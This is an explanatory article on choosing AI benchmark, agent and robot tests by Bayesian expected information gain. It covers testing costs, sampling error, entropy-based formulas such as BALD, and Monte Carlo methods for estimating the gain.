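# Choosing Tests for AI Systems by Expected Information Gain

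## Why choose AI tests one at a time?

Bayesian experimental design is a statistical method for deciding which measurement to make next. The experimenter writes down her beliefs about an unknown quantity as probabilities, works out how much she would learn about it on average from each possible experiment, and runs the one she expects to learn the most from. Evaluators of AI systems now use the method to pick benchmark questions, agent tasks and robot trials. The obvious alternatives, running every test or a random sample of them, quickly get expensive.

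### What a test costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved when the benchmark began. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) limits a model to one attempt per problem, with a maximum of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. One run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $20,000 and solved two problems. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets, which brought total spending to more than $220,000 and the number of solved problems to five.

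Most tests are far cheaper, but evaluators run a lot of them. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) paid about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts at agent tasks, or just under $2 each. (An agent here is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps.) Costs varied widely. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) found in the leaderboard's records a median price of $163 for one run of 50 software-repair tasks, with the cost per task ranging from 8 cents to $32. The most expensive run on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks, cost $2,829.

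These prices may be inaccurate. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recomputed costs from the leaderboard's token logs and found that one run with a published cost of $489.29 came to only $41.76. The difference came from how cached prompts were accounted for. On the other hand, the $40,000 covered only one attempt per task for each agent. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight attempts per task would cost about $320,000.

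Labour is the scarce resource in robot testing, because somebody has to reset the scene by hand after every trial. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* that changing the task can mean rearranging the objects or even swapping the robot. For *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran 2,331 real-world trials of a robot policy, the learned program that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The trials covered three tabletop tasks and took about a minute each, or nearly 39 hours in total.

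Calendar time can also be limited. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some safety testers say they get days to study a model before its release, instead of the weeks they used to get.

### What random sampling buys

The standard way to run fewer tests is to draw them uniformly at random from the pool and report the share that the system passes. This needs no theory of the system, and the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true pass rate over many repeated draws. However, its precision improves slowly as tests are added. If the true pass rate is p and the tester runs n tests, the standard error (the typical distance between estimate and truth) is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a pass rate of 50%, 100 tests give a standard error of 5 percentage points and 400 tests give 2.5.

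So halving the error takes four times as many tests. At $300 a test, going from 100 to 400 would raise the cost from $30,000 to $120,000 and reduce the error by only 2.5 points. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives 10 to 60 trials as a common range in robot manipulation. For a robot that succeeds half the time, the success rate measured over ten trials has a standard error of almost 16 points. About one time in three, the robot will score 30% or lower, or 70% or higher, by chance.

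The formula overestimates the error when the sample makes up a large part of the pool. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent in daily use, with a benchmark of 519 questions that takes about three hours to run. Random samples of 100 questions missed the full score by 2.94 points on average, and samples of 200 missed it by 1.79. The square-root rule alone would have given about 2.08 for the larger samples. The error was smaller than that because 200 questions cover 38.5% of the benchmark, leaving fewer results to estimate.

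Random sampling also spends money on tests whose results are easy to predict. If every agent tested over the past year has passed a question, the next agent will very likely pass it too, and the tester will learn almost nothing from the result.

### A weak agent or a strong one

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new coding agent is "weak" or "strong", and these are the only two possibilities. The agent is the *system under test*, and whether it is weak or strong is the *target*. Each task the company could give the agent is a *test*, and the *outcome* is a pass or a fail. Chance affects the outcome even when the task stays the same. For example, Epoch AI saw GPT-6 Astra solve one of the Erdős problems in two attempts out of four. Before any testing, the company gives each possibility a probability of 50%. These probabilities are its *prior*, and the probabilities it holds after seeing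 outcomes are its *posterior*.

The company has easy, medium and hard tasks, and its records of earlier agents show how often weak and strong ones pass each kind.

| Task | Weak agent passes | Strong agent passes | Probability of "strong" after a pass | Probability of "strong" after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 51% | 33% |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Hard | 5% | 10% | 67% | 49% |

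The pass rates in this table form a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that uses little compute to predict the results of tests nobody has run yet. Bayes' rule gives the last two columns. For example, after a pass on a medium task, the probability of "strong" is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A fail on the easy task would lower the company's belief from 50% to 33%, but it has only a 7.5% chance of happening. Weighting each outcome by its probability, the company's belief would shift by an average of 2.5 points on an easy or a hard task and 30 points on a medium one. A rule that scores each candidate test in this way is an *acquisition function*, and the test with the highest score runs next. The average shift in belief is a stopgap that works for two possibilities. Expected information gain instead scores a test by how much it is expected to reduce entropy, a general measure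 of uncertainty.

The choice of task greatly affects how many tests the company needs. Suppose it stops as soon as it is 95% sure either way. If the agent is strong, this takes about five medium tasks on average, compared with more than 150 easy ones.

### The testing loop

Written out as a procedure, the method is short.

1. State a prior for the target and choose a surrogate model.
2. Use the acquisition function to score every test that has not run yet.
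3. Run the test with the highest score and record the outcome.
4. Update the probabilities. The posterior from this round is the prior for the next.
5. Stop if the budget has run out or the remaining uncertainty is small enough. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In the example, a pass on a medium task raises the company's confidence from 50% to 80%. A second pass raises it to 94%, just short of the company's threshold, and a third raises it to 98.5%, so the company stops testing. If the agent fails the second task instead, confidence falls back to 50% and the company has to keep testing.

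Real targets are more complex than a choice between two labels. Liao and colleagues wanted to know how well their robot would score at each of several hundred arrangements of object position, table height and camera viewpoint. One of their surrogate models is a Gaussian process, which treats similar arrangements as likely to produce similar scores, so each trial also gives information about similar arrangements. The model predicts a score for every untried arrangement and measures how uncertain that prediction is. Their simplest acquisition function picks the arrangement with the most uncertain prediction. They had already run every arrangement on the real robot, so they could replay the loop on the recorded scores and check its predictions against them.

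The loop needs initial data. She and Lin fitted their models to 287 earlier runs of the same agent. Liao and colleagues had no earlier runs, so they used the first 30 of their 100 trials to test random arrangements. Anwar and colleagues, who compared several robot policies across many tasks, began by running every policy three times on one random task. After that, their procedure picked the highest-scoring pair of policy and task in each round, except for a 10% chance of picking a pair at random to keep exploring.

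These methods were first developed outside AI. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built on Claude Shannon's theory of communication to measure the information gained from experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". *Information theory and alternate hypothesis tests* (1966), a paper from the RAND Corporation, applied Lindley's measure to sequential testing, where the experimenter decides after each observation whether to continue. Kathryn Chaloner and Isabella Verdinelli reviewed the Bayesian literature on design in 1995. Educational testers developed much the same procedure for testing people. In computerised adaptive testing, an examinee who answers correctly tends to get a harder question next, and one who answers wrongly an easier one. The approach also suits defence testing, since a trial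 of a large system can be extremely expensive. In simulations from 2017, choosing each defence test by expected information gain gave a statistically significant improvement over choosing at random.

### Average scores, rankings and failures

The loop will pursue whatever target the tester gives it, and AI evaluators want at least three different things.

One goal is to estimate an average score, such as the share of 500 tasks an agent would pass. The chosen tests must then represent the whole pool, including the easy ones. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) tried a rule that sorts tasks into categories by features such as code repository and text length, then takes one from each category in turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, running GPT 5.2 Codex on only 100 tasks chosen by this rule cut the cost from $225 to $47, and the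 estimate missed the full score by 0.8 points. This example is favorable to the rule, which had the lowest median error on five of the study's ten benchmarks when choosing a fifth of the tasks. Other rules matched or beat it on the other five.

Another aim is to estimate an underlying ability, or to rank systems. Tasks that every system passes, or that none do, are useless for this. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed, and found that rankings stayed accurate in conditions where score predictions got much worse. Across five ways of splitting the data, the best selection rules kept a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full benchmark, while the share of variation in scores that they could predict dropped from 90% to as little as 54%.

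But rankings can be unreliable too. On 48 repair tasks, Srinivasan and Menzies found no statistically significant difference between a run that cost $34.16 and the leading run, which cost $170.78 and scored 14.6 points higher. Reliability also depends on what is being ranked. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) rated benchmarks on a scale where 1 means a perfectly reproducible order. Rankings of complete agents scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Even infinitely many extra tasks would raise the figure for models by at most 0.097, because most of the uncertainty comes from trying each model with too few scaffolds. So a tester who wants to rank models needs candidate tests that vary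 the scaffold, however well she chooses the tasks.

The remaining aim is to find failures, usually to study or fix them. The best tests for this are the ones the system will probably fail. Asgari and colleagues had a separate language model judge how difficult each SWE-bench Verified task looked, and ran the hardest first. This exposed failures on 53.0% of the selected tasks, compared with 27.4% of a random sample. A tester cannot switch aims afterwards. Using the difficult selection to estimate the overall pass rate would give 47%, while the random sample gives nearly 73%.

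### Fixed subsets and adaptive choice

The category rule and the 30–70% filter are both careful ways to choose tests, but they determine the whole list before the new system runs. An adaptive tester uses each result to help choose the next test, so two systems may get quite different questions.

Choosing tests one at a time is slower. A tester with a fixed list can run everything at once. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, spread their evaluations over hundreds of virtual machines and cut the time from weeks to hours. An adaptive tester must wait for each result before choosing the next test. If the 68 Erdős problems ran strictly one after another and every attempt used its full 72 hours, the benchmark would take 204 days. Choosing tests in small batches is the natural compromise. The delay matters much less for robots, since one arm can only do one trial at a time anyway.

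Adaptive tests can also be less convenient to run. In She and Lin's comparison, an adaptive method estimated the full score from 200 questions most accurately. They still deployed a fixed subset, with questions spread evenly over the range of difficulty, because it was simpler to operate.

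## What is expected information gain?

Expected information gain (EIG) relies on *entropy*, which measures uncertainty over any number of possibilities, from two labels to every pass rate between 0% and 100%.

### Entropy

Entropy is average surprise. If a tester gives an event probability p and the event happens, her surprise is −log₂ p bits. An event she thought 50% likely brings 1 bit of surprise, one she thought 25% likely brings 2 bits, and one she was certain of brings none. Before she learns which possibility is true, she can average the surprise over all of them:

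H = −Σ p log₂ p

If the company thinks its agent is equally likely to be weak or strong, the entropy is 1 bit, the highest value for two possibilities. Once the company is 80% sure, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits. At 95%, where it planned to stop testing, the entropy is 0.286 bits. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), but the unit doesn't change which test scores highest.

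### The expected fall in entropy

Write θ for the target, D for the results so far, x for a candidate test and y for its outcome. The tester currently believes p(θ | D). If she ran x and saw y, she would believe p(θ | D, x, y). The EIG of the test is

EIG(x) = H[p(θ | D)] − E_y H[p(θ | D, x, y)]

where E_y is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities that her surrogate model gives them. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, use "information gain" for the fall in entropy from one particular outcome. The tester can't maximise that directly, because she has to choose the test before she sees the outcome, so she maximises its average.

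Suppose the company can choose between three tests and again starts at 50%. Test B has the same pass rates as the earlier medium task.

| Test | Weak agent passes | Strong agent passes | Chance of a pass | "Strong" after a pass | "Strong" after a fail | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 99% | 97% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 0.011 |
| B | 20% | 80% | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.278 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

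Either result of test B leaves the company 80% sure of one label, which cuts the entropy from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, so the EIG is 0.278 bits. A fail on test A would cut the entropy by 0.35 bits, more than either result of B, but it has only a 3% chance. A pass would cut it by just 0.0003 bits. Weighted by probability, the average cut gives test A an EIG of 0.011 bits, about one twenty-sixth of B's.

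Test C is a coin flip for both kinds of agent, so the company learns nothing from it, even though its outcome is exactly as hard to predict as test B's.

### Four formulas for the same quantity

The definition is easy to interpret but often hard to compute. Some algebra turns it into three other formulas.

The derivation starts from the fact that a tester's current belief is the average of the beliefs she might hold after the test. With test B, for example, half of 80% plus half of 20% is 50%. She can therefore write both entropies in the definition as averages over the same pairs of target and outcome. Subtracting them leaves the logarithm of a ratio:

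EIG(x) = E_θ,y log [ p(θ | D, x, y) / p(θ | D) ]

Now hold the outcome fixed and average over θ first. The result is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from prior to posterior, which measures how far the outcome moved the tester's belief. It is zero if the belief stayed the same and positive otherwise. Averaging over outcomes gives the second formula:

EIG(x) = E_y KL( p(θ | D, x, y) ‖ p(θ | D) )

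For the third, multiply the top and bottom of the ratio by p(y | x, D), the overall probability of the outcome. The top becomes the joint probability of target and outcome, and the bottom becomes what that joint probability would be if the two were unrelated:

EIG(x) = E_θ,y log [ p(θ, y | x, D) / ( p(θ | D) p(y | x, D) ) ] = I(θ; y | x, D)

Expected information gain is the mutual information between the target θ and the outcome y. It is symmetric, so learning the outcome would give as much information about the target, on average, as learning the target would give about the outcome.

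That symmetry leads to the fourth formula. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of posterior to prior equals p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, D). Put this into the average and split the logarithm, and the result is a difference between two entropies of the outcome:

EIG(x) = H[p(y | x, D)] − E_θ H[p(y | x, θ)]

The algebra relies on two assumptions. The first is that picking a test doesn't change the tester's belief about the target before she sees the outcome. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) assume this throughout their survey, *Optimal experimental design*. The second is that earlier results wouldn't help her predict the next one if she knew θ. Rainforth and colleagues note that this usually holds. If it doesn't, she can replace p(y | x, θ) with p(y | x, θ, D).

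### Uncertainty minus noise

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) named the fourth formula Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. The paper is about active learning, in which a machine-learning system chooses its own training examples. In the formula, H[p(y | x, D)] is the tester's total uncertainty about the outcome, and E_θ H[p(y | x, θ)] is the noise, the uncertainty she would still have on average if she knew the target.

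For the three tests, the subtraction looks like this:

| Test | Total uncertainty | Noise | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.194 | 0.184 | 0.011 |
| B | 1 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(The entries for test A don't subtract exactly because of rounding.) The "disagreement" is between the predictions for different values of θ. As *BatchBALD* (2019) explains, the score is high when the overall prediction is uncertain but each value of θ gives a confident prediction. Every strong agent would pass a perfect test, and every weak agent would fail it. Such a test would have 1 bit of total uncertainty, no noise, and an EIG of 1 bit.

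A pass/fail test has an expected information gain of at most 1 bit, because its outcome never has more than 1 bit of entropy. A tester therefore needs at least four such tests to identify one of 16 equally likely possibilities with certainty.

BALD is usually the easiest formula to compute because the outcome is normally much simpler than the target. A pass or fail has one unknown probability, while the target might be a long list of abilities, or a whole function that gives the robot's score at every arrangement. Houlsby and colleagues point out that the entropy of such a function isn't well defined, since the function has infinitely many dimensions.

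The other reason is that the original definition requires many more posteriors. For 500 pass/fail tests, the tester has to work out what she would believe after each of 1,000 possible results. With BALD she needs only her current posterior. She samples values of θ from it, looks up the pass probability for each value, and subtracts the average of the entropies from the entropy of the average probability.

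Sometimes she can avoid the sampling as well. Houlsby and colleagues assume that the probability of a positive outcome is Φ(f), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and f is an unknown number with a roughly Gaussian posterior. In testing terms, f would be the system's aptitude for one test. If f has mean μ and variance σ², then

EIG ≈ h( Φ( μ / √(σ² + 1) ) ) − C / √(σ² + C²) × exp( −μ² / (2(σ² + C²)) )

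Here h(p) is the entropy of a pass/fail outcome with pass probability p, and C = √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04. The shortcut for the noise term is off by at most 0.27%, but using a Gaussian posterior can add further error.

A tester gives any test with μ = 0 a 50% chance of a pass, but the test's EIG also depends on σ. If σ is 2, aptitudes one standard deviation below and above the mean have pass probabilities of about 2% and 98%, and the EIG is about 0.54 bits. If σ is 0.2, those probabilities are 42% and 58%, and the EIG is only 0.02 bits, because the tester is already fairly sure that the test is close to a coin flip.

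A simpler rule, *maximum entropy sampling*, ignores the noise and picks the test with the most uncertain outcome. It makes the same choice as EIG when every test is equally noisy. For example, Liao and colleagues' simplest rule picked the robot arrangement with the most uncertain prediction, which is equivalent to using EIG for a Gaussian process with constant noise. Pass/fail tests are not equally noisy, because the noise depends on the pass probability. Houlsby and colleagues describe demonstrations in which maximum entropy sampling repeatedly picks noisy examples. A tester who used it here would have no reason to prefer B to C.

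### Information about what?

EIG always refers to a particular target, and changing the target can change the best test. Rainforth and colleagues note that the target can be a parameter of the surrogate model or almost any other unknown quantity, including a future prediction, as long as the tester can simulate its values together with test outcomes.

This matters when the surrogate model has unknowns that the tester doesn't care about, which statisticians call *nuisance parameters*. Say the company thinks its automatic grader is equally likely to be strict or lenient. On one task, any agent passes 90% of the time with a lenient grader and 10% of the time with a strict one. This task has an EIG of 0.531 bits, nearly double that of test B, if the target includes both the agent and the grader, but its EIG is zero if the target is only the agent.

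BALD gives the right answer only if the tester averages over her uncertainty about the grader before computing the noise. The agent then has a 50% chance of passing whether it is weak or strong, so the noise is 1 bit. This equals the total uncertainty, so the test scores zero. If she skipped the averaging, she would spend her budget learning about the grader instead of the agent.

Huan and colleagues give a physical example: a substance spreads from an unknown source, and an experimenter can place one sensor. The best position for locating the source is quite different from the best position for predicting the later concentration at a given point. The usual form of BALD targets the model's parameters, and *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) criticises this choice as a poor fit when the aim is good predictions.

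### Gains over several tests

EIG is never negative because it is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which cannot be negative. It is zero only if the outcome is independent of the target, as with test C.

A single outcome can still leave the tester more uncertain than before. Suppose the company is 80% sure the agent is "strong" after one pass on test B and considers running B again. A fail would bring the company back to 50%. The agent has a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% chance of passing, so the total uncertainty about the result is 0.904 bits, and the noise is still 0.722. The repeat therefore has an EIG of 0.182 bits, down from 0.278 for the first run.

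If the agent fails the repeat, the company returns to 50% and its entropy rises from 0.722 bits to 1. This rise does not mean that the result gave negative information. Morris DeGroot argues in *Changes in Utility as Information* that a result that spreads out the tester's beliefs is just as informative as one that concentrates them, because it warns her that her earlier belief may have been wrong. He values a result by how much better her best new decision is than her old one, judged by her new beliefs. When the decision is which probabilities to report and the score is logarithmic, this value is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

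| Result of the repeat | Probability | Fall in entropy (bits) | Kullback–Leibler divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 68% | 0.399 | 0.117 |
| Fail | 32% | −0.278 | 0.322 |
| Average | | 0.182 | 0.182 |

The two measures rank the results in opposite orders but have the same average, so they always agree on which test to run.

Gains from successive tests add up, by the chain rule for mutual information:

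I(θ; y₁, y₂) = I(θ; y₁) + I(θ; y₂ | y₁)

Before any testing, two runs of B have a combined EIG of about 0.46 bits, with 0.278 from the first and 0.182 from the second. The second run adds less because it partly repeats what the company learned from the first. The total can't exceed the company's initial 1 bit of entropy, however many tests it runs. For adaptive testing, Rainforth and colleagues add the condition that the tester must update her beliefs about every unknown in the surrogate model, including the nuisance parameters, after each result.

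### The Gaussian case

There is a simple formula for outcomes that are numbers with Gaussian noise. Suppose the tester's belief about θ is Gaussian with variance s², and the outcome equals θ plus independent noise with variance n². A Gaussian with variance v has entropy ½ log₂(2πe v). The outcome has variance s² + n² when she doesn't know θ, and n² when she does. Subtracting the two entropies cancels the constants:

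EIG = ½ log₂(1 + s²/n²)

The ratio s²/n² is the signal variance divided by the noise variance. A ratio of 3 gives ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit.

For example, a random sample of 100 tests with a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so the noise variance is 25. If the tester's belief about the true pass rate has a standard deviation of 8.66 points, the signal variance is 75 and the ratio of signal to noise variance is 3. Running the sample gives her 1 bit of information and halves her standard deviation to 4.33 points.

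Each further bit of information halves the margin of error again but takes four times as much data as the one before. The second bit takes four more samples of 100, and the third takes 16 more such samples. This is the square-root rule for random sampling, expressed in bits.

With several unknowns, the variances become covariance matrices, and the EIG is half the logarithm of the ratio of the prior determinant to the posterior determinant. *cvxoptdes* (2026), which describes software for designing experiments, notes that maximising this in linear regression is equivalent to the classical method of D-optimal design. Huan and colleagues explain that D-optimal designs minimise the volume of the confidence region for the unknowns.

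In these linear Gaussian models, the posterior variance depends on which tests the tester runs but not on their results. She could plan the whole schedule before testing starts, because waiting for each result before choosing the next test would give her no extra information. With pass/fail tests, however, each result affects how informative the next test will be.

### Why use entropy?

Testers can measure uncertainty in other ways, such as by the variance of the target or the chance that their best guess is wrong. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, Lindley proposed using the information in the posterior (the negative of its entropy) as the experimenter's utility when her only goal is to learn.

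That is a reasonable proposal, but it doesn't rule out other measures, such as variance and the chance of a wrong guess, which also fall on average when the tester collects data. DeGroot attributes to Lindley the claim that only entropy has gains that add up, and disproves it by showing that gains add up in the same way for every measure that comes from a decision problem.

Entropy does have one advantage over variance. Huan and colleagues note that EIG stays the same under any one-to-one change of scale, so it doesn't matter whether the tester describes ability as a pass rate or as the logarithm of the odds of passing. With variance, switching between those scales could change which test looks best.

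A stronger argument comes from Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*. He observes that scientists rarely have a clear idea of how useful their results will be, so he treats reporting a belief as the decision itself. The scientist reports a probability for each possible value of θ and receives a score once the truth is known. Bernardo requires the scoring rule to be smooth and to satisfy two further conditions:

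- It must be *proper*, so that the scientist maximises her expected score only by reporting what she really believes.
- It must be *local*, so that the score depends only on the probability she gave to the true value, and not on how she divided the rest.

Only rules of the form A log q(θ) + B(θ) qualify, where q(θ) is the probability she reported for the true value θ. B(θ) does not affect the choice of test because its expected value is the same before and after testing.

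If the company reports 50% for each label, it scores log₂ 0.5 = −1 whichever label is true. After a pass on test B it reports 80% for "strong", which scores −0.322 if the agent is strong and −2.322 if it is weak. By the company's own beliefs, its expected score is then −0.722, which is minus the entropy of those beliefs. Its expected score after a fail is the same, so test B should raise the company's score by 0.278 on average, which is the test's EIG. If the company believed 80% but exaggerated and reported 99%, its expected score would fall to −1.34.

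The constant A acts as a price for information. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about forecasters paid under a logarithmic rule. If the constant is $1,000 a bit, test B would be worth $278 to the company and test A about $11.

Locality is the weakest part of the argument. A later essay with the same title as Bernardo's paper, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, calls it reasonable but harder to motivate than properness. If a pass rate is 71%, a report of 70% seems to deserve more credit than a report of 20%, but a local rule can't give credit for being close. Locality has no effect when there are only two possibilities, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other. Bernardo's argument therefore gives the company no special reason to use logarithms in the weak-or-strong example.

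### The value of a decision

The main objection to EIG is that people usually run tests to decide something. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) uses the decision-maker's own preferences to choose between actions, including whether to experiment at all. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, DeGroot (1962) argues that an experimenter who can list her possible actions and the losses each might bring should presumably base her measure of uncertainty on those losses.

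Sometimes one test is at least as useful as another for every decision. Suppose a faulty grader reverses a quarter of test B's results at random. A weak agent now appears to pass 35% of the time and a strong one 65%, and the EIG drops from 0.278 bits to 0.066. Anyone with the original results could add the same kind of errors herself, so the originals are at least as useful to her whatever she has to decide. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, finds no universal agreement on what counts as a measure of information, and sets out minimal requirements for one. Huan and colleagues list among these that a measure must never rank a test below another whose results could be produced by adding random errors to its own.

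Tests A and B have no such ordering, so which is better depends on the decision. Suppose the company will release its agent unless the probability of "strong" falls below 18%, and it has time for only one test. A fail on B would leave the probability at 20%, so the company would release the agent whatever the result. A fail on A would lower it to 16.7% and stop the release. Test B has 26 times the EIG, but it has no benefit here because its result can't change what the company does. Test A has a small benefit, since a fail is rare and 16.7% is close to the threshold.

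A tester who knows what decision she faces and the loss from each possible mistake should, in principle, choose tests to maximise the value of that decision. Houlsby and colleagues give practical reasons for choosing tests by expected information gain instead. The value of a decision can be very hard to compute, and the tester may not know the losses in advance or may want results that suit many different losses. The last reason applies well to published AI evaluations, because developers, customers and regulators will use the same scores for different purposes.

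A tester who values each run only by how much it improves the immediate decision can also stop too early. Suppose the company only has to name the right label, and after one pass on B it is 80% sure of "strong". One more run can't improve its chance of being right, because a pass would confirm its choice and a fail would leave it at 50%, with no reason to switch. The tester would therefore value the run at zero and stop, even though its EIG is 0.182 bits. Two more runs would raise the company's chance of being right from 80% to 89.6%, because two fails in a row would make it switch to "weak".

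## How is the gain computed, and how far ahead can it plan?

EIG is easiest to compute when a test has only a few possible outcomes, because the tester can list them all. She then has to approximate only the average over her beliefs about the target.

### Pass/fail outcomes

For a pool of pass/fail tests, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Draw N values of the target, θ₁ to θ_N, from the current posterior.
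2. For one candidate test, use the surrogate model to find the probability of a pass under each value. Call these probabilities p₁ to p_N.
3. Average them to get p̄, and compute the entropy h(p̄). This is the total uncertainty.
4. Compute the entropies h(p₁) to h(p_N) and average those. This is the noise.
5. Subtract the noise from the total uncertainty to get the estimated EIG.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other test, using the same N values, and run the test with the highest result.

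With 500 tests and 1,000 samples, the tester needs 500,000 pass probabilities, which a computer can calculate quickly if the surrogate is a simple formula. If the surrogate has nuisance parameters, each probability in step 2 must already be averaged over them.

Using too few samples makes tests look less informative than they are. For example, a weak agent passes test B 20% of the time and a strong one 80%, which gives the test an EIG of 0.278 bits. If the tester draws only two samples, half the time both are weak agents or both are strong, and the estimate is zero. The estimate therefore averages 0.139 bits. With 100 samples, the shortfall is only about 0.003 bits. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) proves that the mean squared error of this method falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples, which is the ordinary rate for random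 sampling.

### Continuous and text outcomes

The time a robot takes to finish a task can be any positive number, and an agent's written answer can be any of a vast number of texts. The tester can't list all these outcomes, so she has to simulate a sample of them. For each simulated outcome y, she needs the logarithm of p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, D). The surrogate model gives the numerator directly. The denominator is the probability of y averaged over every possible value of θ, and she has to estimate it anew for each simulated outcome.

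*Nested Monte Carlo* uses random draws for both averages:

EIG(x) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ log [ p(yₙ | x, θₙ) / ( (1/M) Σₘ p(yₙ | x, θ′ₙₘ) ) ]

The tester draws θₙ from her posterior and uses θₙ to simulate an outcome yₙ. She then draws M fresh values θ′ₙₘ and averages the probability of yₙ under each one.

The logarithm of the inner average is biased, even though the average itself is unbiased. Suppose the true probability of an outcome is 0.2, and the inner average is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The correct logarithm is −2.32, but the two estimated logarithms average −2.53. Because the formula subtracts this term, the tester overestimates the gain by 0.21 bits on average, about three quarters of the EIG of test B. The bias varies between tests and tends to be largest when the probability of an outcome changes sharply with θ, so it can change which test ranks first.

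If the tester increases the number of outer samples, N, but keeps the number of inner samples, M, fixed, the estimate stays biased and converges to the wrong number. She has to increase both, and the total number of draws is N times M. According to *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018), reaching a typical error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² outer samples, with 1/ε inner samples for each. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 nats takes 10,000 × 100 draws, or a million in total, and an error of 0.001 nats takes a billion. Halving the error takes eight times as much computation, compared with four times for an ordinary average. The tester has to repeat the computation for every candidate test in every round.

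One solution is to grade each text as a pass or a fail, which makes the calculation easy again. The grade can't carry more information about the target than the full text does, and it may carry much less.

### Faster estimates

Nested Monte Carlo is wasteful because it recomputes the inner average from scratch for every simulated outcome, even though similar outcomes usually have similar probabilities. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) replaces the inner average with an approximation that is learned once and then reused. The amounts of computation needed for learning and sampling are then added instead of multiplied, and halving the error takes only four times as much computation.

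The tester can learn an approximation of either the overall distribution of outcomes, q(y), or the posterior, q(θ | y). If she uses q(y), her estimate of the gain is too high on average, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the true distribution. For test B, whose true chance of a pass is 50%, an approximation of 60% would give an EIG of 0.308 bits instead of 0.278. If she uses q(θ | y), the estimate is too low on average. Learning q(y) usually suits simple outcomes and complicated targets, and learning the posterior suits the reverse. With either method, if the family of approximations doesn't include the true distribution, some error remains however much computation she uses. A combined method uses the learned posterior to choose better inner samples for nested Monte Carlo. It converges to the right answer, although the final stage is slow again.

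The improvement in accuracy can be large. On a problem about splitting people between two versions of a product, nested Monte Carlo had a root-mean-square error of about 2.2 nats, while the combined method had an error of 0.08 nats with the same amount of computation. The older *Laplace approximation*, which treats the posterior as Gaussian, was the most accurate method there, with an error of 0.04 nats, but the posterior in that problem is in fact Gaussian. On a problem about consumer preferences, the Laplace approximation was slightly worse than nested Monte Carlo (0.43 against 0.40 nats), and learning the distribution of outcomes reduced the error to 0.06 nats.

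A *contrastive bound* doesn't need to learn anything. Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments*, simulate an outcome from one value θ₀ and compare it with L other values drawn from the prior:

EIG(x) ≥ E log [ p(y | x, θ₀) / ( (1/(L+1)) Σₗ p(y | x, θₗ) ) ]

The sum runs from 0 to L, so it includes θ₀. Including θ₀ turns nested Monte Carlo's overestimate of the EIG into an underestimate. A tester can compute both estimates, and the true EIG will lie between them, apart from sampling error.

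The contrastive estimate can't exceed log(L + 1), where L is the number of contrastive samples. The average includes the term for θ₀, so it is at least p(y | x, θ₀)/(L + 1), and the ratio of p(y | x, θ₀) to the average is at most L + 1. With 2,000 contrastive samples, the ceiling is about 11 bits (7.6 nats), however large the true gain is. This is harmless for a single pass/fail test, which can't give more than 1 bit. It matters a lot for a long sequence of tests, because measuring a gain of 20 bits would take at least a million contrastive samples.

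Foster and colleagues wanted a lower bound on the information gain so that they could improve the test and the approximation together. Maximising an overestimate would partly reward bad approximations. Their method adjusts the test in small steps that increase this bound. This works for continuous settings such as a camera angle, but not directly for picking one question from a fixed list.

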